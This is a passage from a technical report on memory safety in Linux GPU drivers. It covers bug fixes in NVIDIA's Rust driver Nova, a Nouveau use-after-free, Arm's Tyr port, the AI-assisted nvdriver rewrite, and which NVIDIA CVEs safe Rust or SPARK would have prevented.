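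The compiler accepted the code because it cannot detect that another processor writes to this memory. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer must account for such writes. The reasoning in the comment is flawed because, although the driver accesses only its own part, Rust's rule applies to everything the reference covers. The code had been in the driver since November 2025.

Krummrich made the first repair, which entered the kernel on 11 March 2026. It changed six small functions that read or advance the positions in the queues. They used volatile reads and writes, which the compiler must carry out exactly as written, but they first created a reference to the shared memory. According to the commit message in the Linux kernel's *laptop-kernel/drivers/gpu/nova-core, branch master*, the new versions use two kernel macros, `dma_read!` and `dma_write!`. The macros calculate a field's address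 and access the field without creating a reference. Krummrich could have wrapped the memory in `Opaque`, a type that stops the compiler from assuming anything about the contents, but that would have needed even more unsafe code.

The functions that return pages took longer to fix. Courbot's first attempt, *[PATCH] gpu* (2026), calculated each address and length by hand in several unsafe blocks. Krummrich asked for a version that did the arithmetic first and created the slices (references to runs of elements) in one place. A review bot based on Anthropic's Claude checked the arithmetic case by case and recommended accepting the patch.

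The third version, *[PATCH v3] gpu* (Courbot, 2026), used pointer projections, a kernel feature that finds part of a structure without creating a reference and checks that the part lies inside the whole. One range ended at `rx - 1`, a safe subtraction because the driver could reach that line only when `rx` was greater than `tx`. But with some compilers and settings, the optimizer could not prove this, and the kernel failed to build.

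The version that Krummrich merged in April avoids those range checks:

```rust
let data = ptr::project!(self.0.as_ptr(), .gspq.msgq.data[0]);

let (tail_end, wrap_end) = if rx <= tx {
    (tx, 0)
} else {
    (MSGQ_NUM_PAGES, tx)
};

unsafe {
    (
        slice::from_raw_parts(data.add(rx), tail_end - rx),
        slice::from_raw_parts(data, wrap_end),
    )
}
```

If the queue has eight pages, `rx` is 6 and `tx` is 2, then `tail_end` is 8. The first slice therefore covers pages 6 and 7, and the second covers pages 0 and 1. The function never creates a reference to the GSP's pages.

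For outgoing commands, the two slices are writable, so Rust does not allow them to overlap. While reviewing the third version, Krummrich noticed that the safety comment did not explain why they never could. The merged version includes that explanation.

In the old code, `&data[rx..tx]` panicked if either position was outside the queue, but `from_raw_parts` does not check the positions, so the function now relies on both being valid. The GSP supplies one of them, and an attacker who controlled the GSP could set it to any number. The driver keeps that position in range by taking it modulo the number of pages. A mistake in this calculation could now cause an out-of-bounds access instead of a panic.

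Courbot intended this code to be temporary. Gary Guo (2026) had already posted an alternative based on I/O projections, which represent part of device memory without exposing it as an ordinary reference. Dave Airlie's pull request for Linux 7.3, in the Linux kernel's *laptop-kernel/drivers/gpu/drm/nova, branch master*, lists Nova's adoption of I/O projections among its changes.

Neither commit message mentions a crash or wrong result. Undefined behaviour often does no visible harm until a new compiler version optimises the code differently, so it was worth fixing even without symptoms.

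### A stack overflow and two unsound macros

On 10 March 2026, Krummrich merged a fix by Tim Kovalenko for a stack overflow. When nova-core created the command queue, it built a table of page addresses as a local variable and then copied the table into shared memory. This took 8,216 bytes of stack. A kernel thread on a 64-bit PC usually has only 16 KB of stack for all the functions in the call chain. Kovalenko's version calculates the entries one at a time and writes each directly into shared memory.

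Neither safe Rust nor SPARK's proofs prevent this. The Rust compiler checks how code uses a local variable but does not limit the variable's size.

Guo found two soundness flaws in `dma_read!` and `dma_write!`, the macros that Krummrich used for his repair. Both flaws concerned how the macros found the address of a field. The first is easiest to see with a packed structure, which has no gaps between its fields:

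```rust
#[repr(C, packed)]
struct Header {
    tag: u8,
    len: u32,
}

let n = dma_read!(buffer, .len);
```

`len` starts at byte 1, but Rust requires an ordinary read of a `u32` to start at an address that is a multiple of four. The old macro did not check alignment and could generate a misaligned read, which is undefined behaviour. Many processors can perform such reads, so a test might not reveal the problem.

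The other flaw involved `Deref`, a feature that lets one type stand in for another. If a type implements it, an expression such as `x.len` can run that type's own code to find `len`. The macros were safe only if no type in device memory implemented `Deref`, and nothing enforced this.

These small flaws matter because the macros belong to the kernel's shared code for device memory. A driver author could have caused undefined behaviour by using them, even without writing any unsafe code. The commit message contains no report of this happening in a driver. Guo's replacement uses the general pointer projections, which handle both cases, and reached the kernel's main branch four days before Krummrich's repair.

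### Wrong lengths, indexes and registers

Most of Nova's other faults did not break Rust's memory rules, and the compiler had no reason to reject them.

Each message from the GSP has a header that includes a length. Courbot (2025) found that Nova miscalculated how much data followed the header, so the code that handled the message could receive extra bytes. This was harmless for the messages Nova used then, which had a fixed layout, but the driver could have misread a variable-length message. Rust's bounds checks did not catch the error because the extra bytes came from inside the queue.

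The indexing fault was more serious. The function that finds incoming messages split the queue at `rx` and kept the second part as `after_rx`. It then used `tx` to mark the end of the messages in `after_rx`, although `tx` counts from the start of the whole queue, as Courtney (2026), in *[PATCH v3 5/5] gpu*, explains. In a queue of eight pages, this could go wrong in two ways:

- If `rx` is 2 and `tx` is 4, the driver should get pages 2 and 3. The faulty code returned four pages, two of which still belonged to the GSP.
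- If `rx` is 5 and `tx` is 7, `after_rx` has only three pages. The faulty code asked for seven, so the driver panicked.

When Courbot reviewed the fix, he called the bug "Another dangerous one!" In C, the second case would have given the driver memory past the end of the queue, but Rust turned it into a crash. The version merged in April has no bounds checks on the slices, so the same mistake there would also have reached past the end.

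In the same series of patches, Courtney also fixed Nova's code for outgoing commands, which failed to keep one page of the queue unused. The queue counts as empty when `rx` equals `tx`, so if the sender filled every page, `tx` would catch up with `rx` and the full queue would look empty.

In January 2026, Timur Tabi fixed a bug in how the driver sets the memory address from which one of the GPU's controllers loads firmware. A register holds the upper bits of this address. The driver converted them to a 16-bit number with Rust's `as` operator, which silently discards any bits that do not fit, so the controller could have loaded data from the wrong place. Tabi added a check that the address fits the register.

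A smaller bug, from July 2025, was in code that read a table in the VBIOS. The code checked that it had at least five bytes, then used bytes 2 to 5, counting from 0, which requires six. With exactly five bytes, a C program would have read one byte past the end, while Rust's bounds check would have prevented the read by panicking.

### Counting the fixes

This tally uses the change logs of the Linux kernel for nova-core. A commit counts if it meets one of these conditions:

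- its title says that it fixes something;
- its message has a "Fixes" tag, which names the earlier commit that introduced the fault;
- developers copied it into an older, maintained kernel for its own sake, and not only because another fix needed it.

The tally excludes commits that affect only comments, formatting, log messages or the build, as well as clean-ups that don't change the driver's behaviour. It runs from the first stub in March 2025 to Linux 7.0.13 in June 2026, except for a gap between 13 September and 16 October 2025. It also includes fixes to the GSP code merged for Linux 7.1 by mid-April.

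| Kind of fault | Fixes | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in unsafe code | 2 | References to memory the GSP can change, in the queue positions and the queue pages |
| Flaws in shared abstractions | 1 | The macros for device memory |
| Logic errors | 8 | Message length; indexing; the unused page; advancing the write position; the VBIOS bounds check; stack use; a possible panic on a missing list entry; default values that the code never set |
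| Hardware misunderstandings | 3 | Layout of the register that identifies the GPU; size of the firmware address register; position of one section in an older firmware format |

Some of these placements are debatable. The stack overflow is a kind of memory problem, but it came from an oversized variable rather than an invalid access. The effects also vary widely. The wrong position in the firmware format did no harm because the firmware loader never used it, according to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/gpu/nova-core, branch v7.0.13*.

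The true number is probably higher, because developers do not always label their fixes. For example, a commit in December 2025 added missing padding to the GSP's structure definitions. Rust treats padding bytes as uninitialised, and reading them as ordinary data is undefined behaviour, so this commit may belong in the first row. Joel Fernandes also added overflow checks to the code that reads FWSEC. He warned that corrupt firmware could make a sum wrap round to a small, plausible offset and pass validation, but his commit has no "Fixes" tag.

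More flaws in shared abstractions have emerged since. The pull request for Linux 7.3 includes a fix for "unbounded lifetimes" in the arguments of functions that handle requests from programs. With an unbounded lifetime, a driver could keep a reference after the request had ended, when the kernel might already have freed the memory, and the compiler would not report an error.

Fixes do not always reach the kernels people run. Linux 7.0.13 has Courtney's fix for the unused page, but its log contains neither the indexing fix nor the April fix to the queue.

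None of the 14 faults appears to have a CVE. The first CVE for Rust code in the kernel was for Android's Binder driver, according to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*. The lack of CVEs for the 14 faults is little evidence of how serious they were, because programs could not submit work through Nova during this period, so an attacker had few ways to reach the faulty code and few machines worth attacking through it.

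### A use-after-free in Nouveau

The Nouveau bug did receive a CVE. Debian's *CVE-2025-38187* traces it to code added in Linux 6.7 that first let Nouveau start the GSP's firmware. The kernel's developers fixed it in 6.16 and 6.15.4, but Debian still lists its 6.12 kernel as needing the fix.

The fault was in `r535_gsp_rpc_push()`, which sends a request to the GSP. If a request is too long for one message, this function sends it in parts. In outline, the faulty code did this:

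```c
send(gsp, msg);             /* sends the first part, then frees msg */

while (remaining > 0)
    send_next(gsp, msg);    /* reads memory that is already free */
```

The function that sends a message also frees the buffer it receives. That works for a short request, because the buffer isn't needed afterwards. A long request is sent in parts, and the function freed the buffer after sending the first part, while the buffer still held the rest. The kernel might have reused the memory before Nouveau sent the remaining parts, in which case Nouveau would have sent the GSP whatever was there. The fix copies the first part into a temporary buffer and sends that, then frees the original after all the parts have been sent.

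Safe Rust would have rejected this code, provided the message was an ordinary owned value:

```rust
fn send(msg: Message) { /* ... */ }

send(msg);
send_rest(&msg);    // error: borrow of moved value: `msg`
```

In Rust, `send` takes ownership of the message, so the caller can't use it after the call. The programmer would have to copy the first part, as Nouveau's developers did, or change `send` so that it only borrows the message. In C, the function's type doesn't show that `send` frees its argument, so the caller has to know it. A Rust programmer who passed the message as a raw pointer and freed it in unsafe code could still make the same mistake.

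Nova also has to split long requests. Courtney added this feature in March 2026, along with 138 lines of tests, according to the kernel history kept by the WireGuard networking project.

Nova had a related problem that Rust could not catch. Until Linux 7.2, the GSP kept running after an administrator detached the driver. Courbot (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/4] gpu*, warned that the GSP might still access shared memory that the kernel had since reused. The driver had released the memory correctly by Rust's rules, but the GSP still had the address. Linux 7.2 added unloading steps that fix this, and a C driver would have needed them too.

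The comparison supports a limited conclusion about kinds of bugs. Nouveau's fault was a mistake about which function owned a buffer, which the Rust compiler catches in safe code. None of the 14 Nova faults was a mistake of this kind. The violations of Rust's memory rules were in unsafe code or in a shared macro, where the developers knew to look for them. The compiler did not catch wrong lengths, indexes and register layouts, though Rust's run-time checks limited the effects of some of them.

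This comparison cannot show that Nova has fewer bugs than Nouveau for its size. The tally covers nearly every labelled fix in Nova over about a year, while CVE-2025-38187 is a single Nouveau fault chosen because it was in similar code. Nouveau has been in the mainline kernel since about 2009 and supports many more GPUs. Its users run games and desktops on it, and so find bugs in code that Nova does not yet have, such as job submission. On the other hand, several Rust specialists have reviewed Nova's small code base closely, and they label as bugs some faults that have never caused a visible failure. Similar faults in a C driver might go unreported for years.

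## Two other Rust drivers: Tyr for Arm Mali and nvdriver for NVIDIA

Arm's Mali GPUs allow a better comparison of Rust and C than Nova and Nouveau, which differ in age, size and number of users. Tyr is a Rust driver for the Mali-G610, and its developers are porting it from Panthor, a C driver already in the Linux kernel that supports the same GPU. Another Rust driver, nvdriver, appeared in late November 2026 and replaces NVIDIA's own kernel driver. Its developer wrote it with the help of AI, outside the kernel's review process.

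### Porting Panthor to Rust

The consultancy Collabora develops Tyr with engineers from Arm and Google. According to the Linux kernel's *rust* commit message, Tyr gives programs the same interface as Panthor and uses Panthor's name, so a graphics library written for Panthor should work with either driver. Collabora's *Upstreaming Tyr* (2026), by Deborah Brouwer, says the great advantage of a port is that the developers already know how to operate the hardware and can concentrate on the Rust.

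The team first tried to convert Panthor to Rust one piece at a time. A few attempts to mix Rust and C this way failed, and work on a separate driver began in January 2025 (Almeida, 2025, *Introduce Tyr*). These attempts probably failed because the parts of a graphics driver share data structures and locks, so each converted piece would need unsafe code to share them with the remaining C. NVIDIA's firmware programs were easier to convert gradually because they were small and isolated.

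### A fairer comparison of bugs

Tyr and Panthor run the same GPU with the same firmware, offer programs the same calls, and rely on much of the same C code in the kernel. Some developers work on both. Collabora's *Linux 7.3* (2026) lists Boris Brezillon, Panthor's main author, among Tyr's contributors.

Researchers could also give both drivers identical input, because a fuzzer that generates malformed calls for Panthor should work on Tyr without changes. Slides from the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference show 11 calls, which create and map buffers, manage address spaces, submit work, and set aside memory for one of the GPU's units. If a call crashed Panthor but Tyr only returned an error, the difference could not be due to the hardware or the workload.

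Tyr would still have two advantages in a bug count. Its developers can copy solutions that Panthor's developers had to work out, so even a second C driver would probably have fewer bugs than the first. Tyr would also get fewer bug reports while it has few users. A fair comparison would only be possible once Tyr does everything Panthor does, and it would have to cover periods when similar numbers of people used each driver. Logic errors should be counted separately because a faithful port copies them. For example, if Panthor writes the wrong value to a register, Tyr probably will too.

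### From a stub to a running microcontroller

Tyr entered the kernel in Linux 6.18, in November 2025, as a stub of about 650 lines. It could attach to the GPU, turn it on, read information about it and shut it down. In February 2026, TheJH (2026) pointed out in *not capable of much* that the driver in the kernel still did little else. One of Tyr's developers replied that the team could not boot the GPU's firmware until three more Rust abstractions reached the kernel.

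The firmware runs on a microcontroller unit (MCU) inside the GPU and helps schedule the GPU's work. Programs put commands into queues, and the firmware assigns the queues to the hardware. The driver can't get the GPU to draw anything until the MCU is running.

On 2 March 2026, Brouwer posted a second version of the code that starts the MCU, in a series that included Brouwer (2026), *drm/tyr*. By late April, the series had grown to 20 patches in its fourth version, *drm/tyr* (2026). That version depended on at least four other sets of patches still under review, one of them in its twelfth version. The eighth version, *drm/tyr*, had only seven patches, probably because maintainers had merged some of the groundwork.

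Some changes between versions let the compiler check more of the code. Early code sent commands to the GPU's memory management unit as raw numbers. Brouwer replaced these with a type, `MmuCommand`, that lists the permitted commands, and adopted the kind of register descriptions that Nova had introduced. She also added a run-time check that rejects requests for zero-byte buffers. The code reached the kernel in Linux 7.3, about a year after the stub.

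### Memory objects, page tables and address spaces

To start the MCU, Tyr has to put the firmware where the GPU can read it. The kernel already had a Rust abstraction for loading a firmware file into system memory, but the GPU can't read the file there. The three missing abstractions cover the remaining steps.

The first is for GEM objects, the buffers in which Linux graphics drivers keep the GPU's data. Each has a reference count so that the kernel can free it once nothing uses it. Asahi Lina wrote the original Rust abstraction. Linux 6.16, released in July 2025, included a basic version that could represent a buffer but not allocate memory for it. In June 2026, Lyude Paul and Danilo Krummrich added support for allocating ordinary system memory, which Mali GPUs need because they have no memory of their own.

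The GPU then has to find the buffer through its page tables. Collabora's *Building Tyr in Rust part 3 managing GPU memory* (2026) explains that the G610's tables have the same format as those of a 64-bit Arm processor. Tyr therefore calls io-pgtable, a kernel library that builds tables in this format, and needs no page-table code of its own. With 4 KiB pages, a 64 KiB piece of firmware takes 16 entries, each containing the physical address of one page, and the driver still has to supply the correct addresses.

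The driver also needs a record of which buffer occupies which range of GPU addresses. A third library, GPUVM, keeps this record. Suppose a program has placed a ten-page buffer, A, at pages 0 to 9 of its address space and now wants a two-page buffer, B, at pages 4 and 5. GPUVM works out the changes:

1. Keep the first four pages of A at pages 0 to 3.
2. Keep the last four pages of A at pages 6 to 9, as a separate mapping.
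3. Put B at pages 4 and 5.

The driver updates the page tables to match. Buffer A now has two mappings, and the driver must not free it until both are gone. In C, the programmer must maintain the reference count by hand. If the count is too low, the kernel may reuse A's memory while the GPU can still write to it. A Rust abstraction can give each mapping its own counted reference to the buffer, so the count changes automatically when a mapping is created or removed.

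In June, Larabel (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* that Krummrich had submitted the GPUVM abstraction for Linux 7.2. Most of the driver changes in that batch were for Nova, and only a few were for Tyr.

With all three in place, Tyr can boot the MCU. The GPU has a limited number of slots for active address spaces, so Tyr first assigns one to the firmware's address space. It then points the memory management unit at the page tables, starts the MCU, and sets up the interface for sending requests to the firmware.

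### What Tyr cannot yet do

The mainline version of Tyr still can't run a program's work on the GPU. The 2025 slides list fences and the DRM scheduler as two further pieces that only the team's own version had. Asahi Lina and Christian König argued over this scheduler's lifetime rules in 2023, so the hardest abstraction may be yet to come.

The team keeps a much more advanced prototype outside the mainline kernel. In June 2025 it could already start the MCU and run trivial jobs, using Lina's abstractions for the scheduler and fences. Collabora's *Racing karts on a Rust GPU kernel driver* describes a later stage, in which the prototype matched the C driver by drawing a rotating cube at over 500 frames per second without waiting for the display. The developers then tried the GNOME desktop and were able to log in.

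Rendering a single cube doesn't test speed much, since the kernel driver only has to pass on a stream of small, similar jobs. It tests correctness better, because the developers would have seen glitches in the picture if the driver had ignored dependencies between jobs.

### nvdriver, a rewrite with the help of AI

Eric Hartford, known for the Dolphin language models, released nvdriver 0.1 on 29 November 2026 through QuixiAI, his organisation on GitHub. nvdriver replaces only NVIDIA's kernel module and keeps NVIDIA's own libraries, whereas Nova's developers intend their driver to work with open-source graphics libraries. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) explains that keeping NVIDIA's libraries lets existing programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs, run without changes. nvdriver also uses NVIDIA's firmware.

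Hartford started with his Tesla V100, a 2017 data-centre card that NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver doesn't support, according to SecurityDog's *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (2026). He used AI to reverse engineer version 580.178.04 of NVIDIA's driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) identifies the AI as Anthropic's Claude. Hartford also wanted to remove NVIDIA's software limits, such as a cap on simultaneous video encoding sessions and a block on direct transfers between consumer cards.

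nvdriver is not all Rust. In InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Says It Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You. Yeah, Not Yet*, Mark Bartlett, who read the code but did not install it, quotes a setting from a C file in a folder named `kernel-open/nvidia`. OpenRM has a folder of the same name for the code that connects it to Linux, so nvdriver may include some of NVIDIA's C. Version 0.2 followed on 1 December and moved more of the memory management from C to Rust. The first release therefore did at least part of this critical work in C.

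### Which GPUs it runs on

The project lists nine generations of NVIDIA GPUs as supported, from Maxwell to Rubin, but it has verified only the V100 on real hardware. It marks every other family "verified offline", which, according to Bartlett, means the developers checked the Rust code against NVIDIA's machine code in a CPU emulator. Such a test can show that both versions compute the same value for a register, but not that a real GPU will start.

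Bartlett collected the reports that users had posted by 1 December, and Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, added some a day later:

| Card | Result on real hardware |
|---|---|
| Tesla V100, server version | Works; the project took its benchmarks on this card |
| Tesla V100, PCIe version | Works at the normal memory clock; hangs and invalid results at nvdriver's default |
| RTX 3090 | CUDA works; reading another card's memory directly froze the machine |
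| RTX 4060, RTX 3050 Ti Laptop | CUDA ran in short tests |
| RTX 3080 Laptop | The driver attaches but never initialises the GPU's engines |
| Tesla P100 | Start-up stops partway |
| CMP 90HX, a card for cryptocurrency mining | Start-up fails |

These results may already be out of date. On 1 December, Bartlett listed an AD107 GPU whose firmware never started, and the RTX 4060 that Langner mentions uses the same chip. Nobody had yet tested nvdriver with a monitor attached, and it still lacked desktop graphics through OpenGL and Vulkan. Hartford told the owner of a GTX 1650 that nvdriver wasn't ready for everyday use.

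### The speed gain on the V100

According to headlines, nvdriver performs up to 23 percent better than NVIDIA's driver. The numbers come from the project's own tests on the V100. Memory bandwidth rose 26.8 percent, from 822 to 1,042 GB/s. Matrix calculations ran 9.7 percent faster, and llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, processed prompts 12.3 percent faster.

Bartlett traced the gain to a memory overclock. nvdriver sets the memory clock in steps of 13.5 MHz. Its default setting of 82 gives 1,107 MHz, while NVIDIA's normal speed is 877.5 MHz, a setting of 65. The default is therefore 26.2 percent faster, almost exactly the gain in bandwidth. The other two tests depend less on memory and gained less. SecurityDog and Langner both report that the two drivers perform nearly the same at the normal clock. nvdriver was about 3.5 percent slower at generating text on the V100.

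The project calls 1,107 MHz a factory specification, but NVIDIA rates the V100S for that speed, a later card with the same chip, and not the V100. nvdriver lowers the clock after the GPU reports a fault, but by then the user's job has failed. Rust doesn't protect against this because 82 and 65 are both valid numbers.

Matching NVIDIA's speed at the normal clock is still a good result for a first release. The developers measured it themselves, on one model of card.

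### What nvdriver suggests about cost

Hartford and a few outside contributors used AI to produce a kernel module that runs CUDA on a V100, while Nova, which NVIDIA's own engineers work on, still can't submit a job. AI has evidently made the first version of a driver much cheaper to develop, but it isn't possible to calculate the savings because none of the early reports includes Hartford's hours or the price of the AI work.

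The comparison with Nova also makes nvdriver look better than it should, because Hartford had a complete driver to imitate and could leave NVIDIA's libraries unchanged. Nova's developers have to design new interfaces, build abstractions that other drivers can share, and satisfy the kernel's reviewers.

Tyr's history gives an idea of how long that second kind of work takes. Its prototype ran small jobs within six months of the start, without any reported use of AI. More than a year then passed before the mainline kernel could even start the MCU. Even if writing the code had taken no time, Tyr's developers would still have spent most of that period waiting for abstractions and revising patches, so AI would have to speed up review as well to shorten it much.

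nvdriver will also need continuing maintenance. NVIDIA's libraries are built to work with a kernel driver of the same version, so a new release from NVIDIA may break nvdriver until somebody updates it. Hartford was looking for co-maintainers within days of nvdriver's first release.

### Why a quick rewrite is not yet evidence of security

A rewrite that starts from machine code could easily contain a lot of unsafe code. Machine code has addresses and offsets but no owners or lifetimes, so raw pointers are the most direct way to express it in Rust. Translated this way, the copy that Lin and colleagues exploited in NVIDIA's C driver might look like this (the code is not from nvdriver):

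```rust
unsafe {
    ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(queue.as_ptr(), buf.as_mut_ptr(), slots);
}
```

This can overflow the buffer just as the C code did, whereas a bounds-checked copy in safe Rust could not. Counting lines of Rust would not distinguish the two.

Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rust for Linux* that pointer arithmetic, unsafe type casts and manual memory management, all common in low-level driver code, might significantly limit what Rust can prevent in kernel drivers in general. To judge nvdriver, a reviewer would have to find out how much of it consists of such code and whether each unsafe block is sound. That takes time even for specialists. Nova's developers reviewed their command queue closely, but undefined behaviour remained in it for months.

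The offline tests don't fill this gap and could even discourage fixes. They compare the Rust code with NVIDIA's, so if NVIDIA's code lacks a bounds check, a Rust version that also lacks it passes. A Rust version that adds the check behaves differently when a message is too long, so a test that includes such a message would report the improvement as an error.

nvdriver also has to accept the calls that NVIDIA's libraries make. A local attacker could therefore probably reach it the way Quarkslab reached OpenRM. The same overlap would make nvdriver easy to test. A researcher could start with the calls that triggered Quarkslab's two bugs. NVIDIA had presumably fixed both in the version that Hartford copied, and the test would show whether the fixes survived the translation.

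## How much of the accelerator stack these efforts cover

On an NVIDIA server, SPARK firmware runs at the bottom of the software stack, and programs in Go, a largely memory-safe language, run near the top. Most of the code in between is C, C++ or closed-source code whose language NVIDIA has not disclosed. Nova is meant to replace part of that code, but it cannot run GPU workloads yet.

### The layers of an NVIDIA server

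The table starts with the code that runs first. The GSP resource manager is firmware that allocates the GPU's memory and processing units. The container tools give packaged programs access to a GPU.

| Layer | Language today | Safer replacement | Safer code in production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and root of trust | Partly SPARK; the rest is not public | SPARK, for the parts NVIDIA has converted | Yes, but which chips is not public |
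| Secure monitor | SPARK; how much is not public | SPARK | Yes, but which chips is not public |
| GSP resource manager | Not public, probably mostly C | None announced | None known |
| Host kernel driver | Mainly C (OpenRM) | Nova, unfinished; nvdriver, days old | No |
| vGPU manager | Not public, probably C or C++ | Nova's vGPU manager, still entering the kernel | No |
| CUDA and other user-mode libraries | Mostly not public, probably C++ | None for CUDA | No |
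| Container tools | Mostly Go, some C | Largely unnecessary | Yes |

OpenRM is production code. Quarkslab notes that NVIDIA began distributing it in 2022 and has officially recommended it for consumer and server hardware since 2024.

The entry for the vGPU manager is inferred from its bugs. jopqior's *Security Bulletin* (2025), a copy of an NVIDIA bulletin, lists a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine make the manager use an uninitialised pointer. Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* describes a 2026 flaw in which the manager wrote past the end of a piece of memory. Safe Rust and fully proved SPARK both rule out these errors.

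CUDA's libraries have only the rights of the program that loads them, so the lack of a safer version matters less than it might appear from the table. The risk is greater for a service that runs strangers' GPU code inside its own process. In open-source graphics, Mesa's Vulkan driver for NVIDIA GPUs has a shader compiler written in Rust, but CUDA programs don't use it.

The layer an attacker reaches first depends on what they already control. A malicious program on a shared server starts with the host kernel driver, and a malicious container image starts with the container tools. An attacker inside a virtual machine starts with the vGPU manager and the GSP's firmware. Attacking the root of trust usually requires physical access or control of another layer first. NVIDIA has put SPARK where a bug would be hardest to repair, but the code that most attackers reach first is still mostly C.

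### How small the safer parts are

OpenRM has roughly a million lines of code. In December 2025, nova-core had 10,127, about 1 percent as many. Nova has grown since, and the counts are not directly comparable, because many of OpenRM's lines are headers full of hardware constants and because OpenRM also runs jobs, drives monitors and links GPUs together. The ratio is a better measure of how much Nova's developers still have to build than of how compact a Rust driver can be.

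NVIDIA's firmware is harder to measure because the company publishes most of it only as binaries. One batch of GSP images that NVIDIA gave to Linux totaled 62 MB, about 1,800 times the size of the SPARK library for device attestation, which compiles to less than 35 KB. A single GPU loads only one of the images, but even an image half the size of the batch would be about 900 times as large as the library.

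This is one of many SPARK components, and AdaCore has not published the sizes of the others. But they run on small controllers with little memory, so their combined size is probably a small fraction of that of the GSP's firmware. Proving the whole GSP image would be much harder, given how badly NVIDIA's first proofs of complicated algorithms went.

### Sorting the flaws in NVIDIA's bulletins

NVIDIA's security bulletins give some idea of what safer languages could prevent. The latest one for its GPU drivers, from 7 December 2026, lists a single flaw, CVE-2026-65152. According to *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026), the Linux kernel driver checks permissions incorrectly, so an ordinary user with access to the GPU can change memory that is shared with the host and should be read-only. Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing, found the flaw, which scores 8.8 out of 10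 for severity.

A Rust driver could also allow writes to read-only memory by mistake. The write stays within allocated memory, so it would pass Rust's bounds checks, and a SPARK proof that the driver has no runtime errors would also succeed. A careful Rust programmer might give read-only memory its own type and offer no function that makes it writable, but the language doesn't require this. Neither the bounds checks nor the proof would therefore have caught the one bug counted from the newest bulletin.

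NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 is much larger, with 114 CVEs. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them are in the display driver, including the firmware and the kernel-mode code for Windows and Linux. The error types include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, integer overflow, type confusion (treating one kind of object as another) and faulty access control. Most of these types are memory errors, but most of the 98 flaws may not be.

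The other 16 flaws are in the vGPU software, and 14 of them are rated high or critical, compared with 63 of the display driver's 98. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) counts one critical, 76 high and 37 medium flaws in the whole bulletin. Security NEXT attributes 63 of the high and 35 of the medium ones to the driver, which leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium in the vGPU software. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, is in the vGPU manager for Linux and scores 9.9.

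The May 2026 bulletin is a more convenient size for a worked example. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws, although TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14. This table sorts seven of them, including the most severe:

| CVE | Layer | Error | Would safe Rust prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
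| CVE-2026-24187 | Linux driver and vGPU manager | Use-after-free | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24193 | Windows and Linux drivers | Out-of-bounds write | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24201 | vGPU manager | Out-of-bounds write | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Windows and Linux kernel-mode drivers | Improper access to GPU resources | Doubtful |
| CVE-2026-24191 | Windows driver | Race between a check and the use of the checked value | Doubtful |
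| CVE-2026-24198 | Linux driver | Race that discloses information | Doubtful |
| CVE-2026-24194 | Linux kernel-mode driver | Improper permission handling | No |

The first three are ordinary memory errors. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes the first as the reuse of freed memory, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026) says the second could let an attacker run code. In safe Rust, the compiler would reject the first, and run-time checks would stop the two writes.

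CVE-2026-24190 is the hardest to place. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* says only that a user could cause improper access to GPU resources, which sounds like a missing permission check. But the security company LevelBlue compared the compiled driver before and after the patch and found two relevant changes:

- Two kinds of write had used the same slot in a structure that keeps track of pointers, so one could overwrite the other. The patch gives one of them its own slot, eight bytes further on.
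- The driver had checked a single byte to decide whether an object was active. It now also checks whether the object has been initialised and whether it has been freed.

The second change looks like a fix for a use-after-free. If the old code followed a pointer to freed memory, safe Rust would have prevented the bug. If "freed" was only a label on an object still in memory, the bug was a logic error that Rust would have allowed. The first change is similarly ambiguous, because Rust would stop code from treating one kind of pointer as another but not from storing the wrong pointer of the right kind.

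For a related reason, it is unclear whether Rust would have prevented the two races. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24191* classifies the flaw as a value changing between when it is checked and when it is used. If the value was in memory that a program could alter, Linux's Rust layer for reading a program's memory would have helped, because it moves forward after each read, which makes it hard to read the same bytes twice by accident. The layer wouldn't have helped if the value was, for example, the state of some hardware. Rust would have prevented CVE-2026-24198 if two threads used the same variable without a lock, but not if each step was properly locked and the steps ran in the wrong order.

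Vulners' *CVE-2026-24194* describes a mistake in handling permissions, like the December flaw, which Rust would not catch.

Safe Rust would therefore have prevented at least three of the seven, and at most six. A finished Nova would have prevented fewer, because it would replace code only on Linux:

- **CVE-2026-24187 and CVE-2026-24193:** Nova would have prevented both, although Windows users would still have had the second.
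- **CVE-2026-24201:** Nova leaves much of the virtualisation to the GSP's firmware, so the faulty code might have moved there instead of disappearing.
- **CVE-2026-24190 and CVE-2026-24198:** The answer depends on what the mistakes really were.
- **CVE-2026-24191 and CVE-2026-24194:** Nova would have prevented neither. The first is in the Windows driver, and the second concerns permissions.

That gives between two and five of the seven for Nova, assuming that its unsafe code is sound.

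Wider use of SPARK in firmware would probably have prevented none of these flaws, since they are described as being in the drivers and the vGPU manager. It might have prevented some of the September flaws, some of which were in firmware. Writing the host driver in SPARK too would have prevented the same three memory errors. NVIDIA could do this in principle, but it has announced no plan to.

Seven flaws are a small, nonrandom sample. The May bulletin also included a buffer overflow caused by an incorrect numeric conversion, which ADGM lists and which Rust's bounds checks would have stopped, so the true share of preventable flaws may be higher. Bulletins also omit flaws that nobody has found or reported. The number of CVEs they listed rose from six in October 2025 to 114 in September 2026, which probably reflects how hard people were looking more than the quality of the code.

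### Container escapes without a memory error

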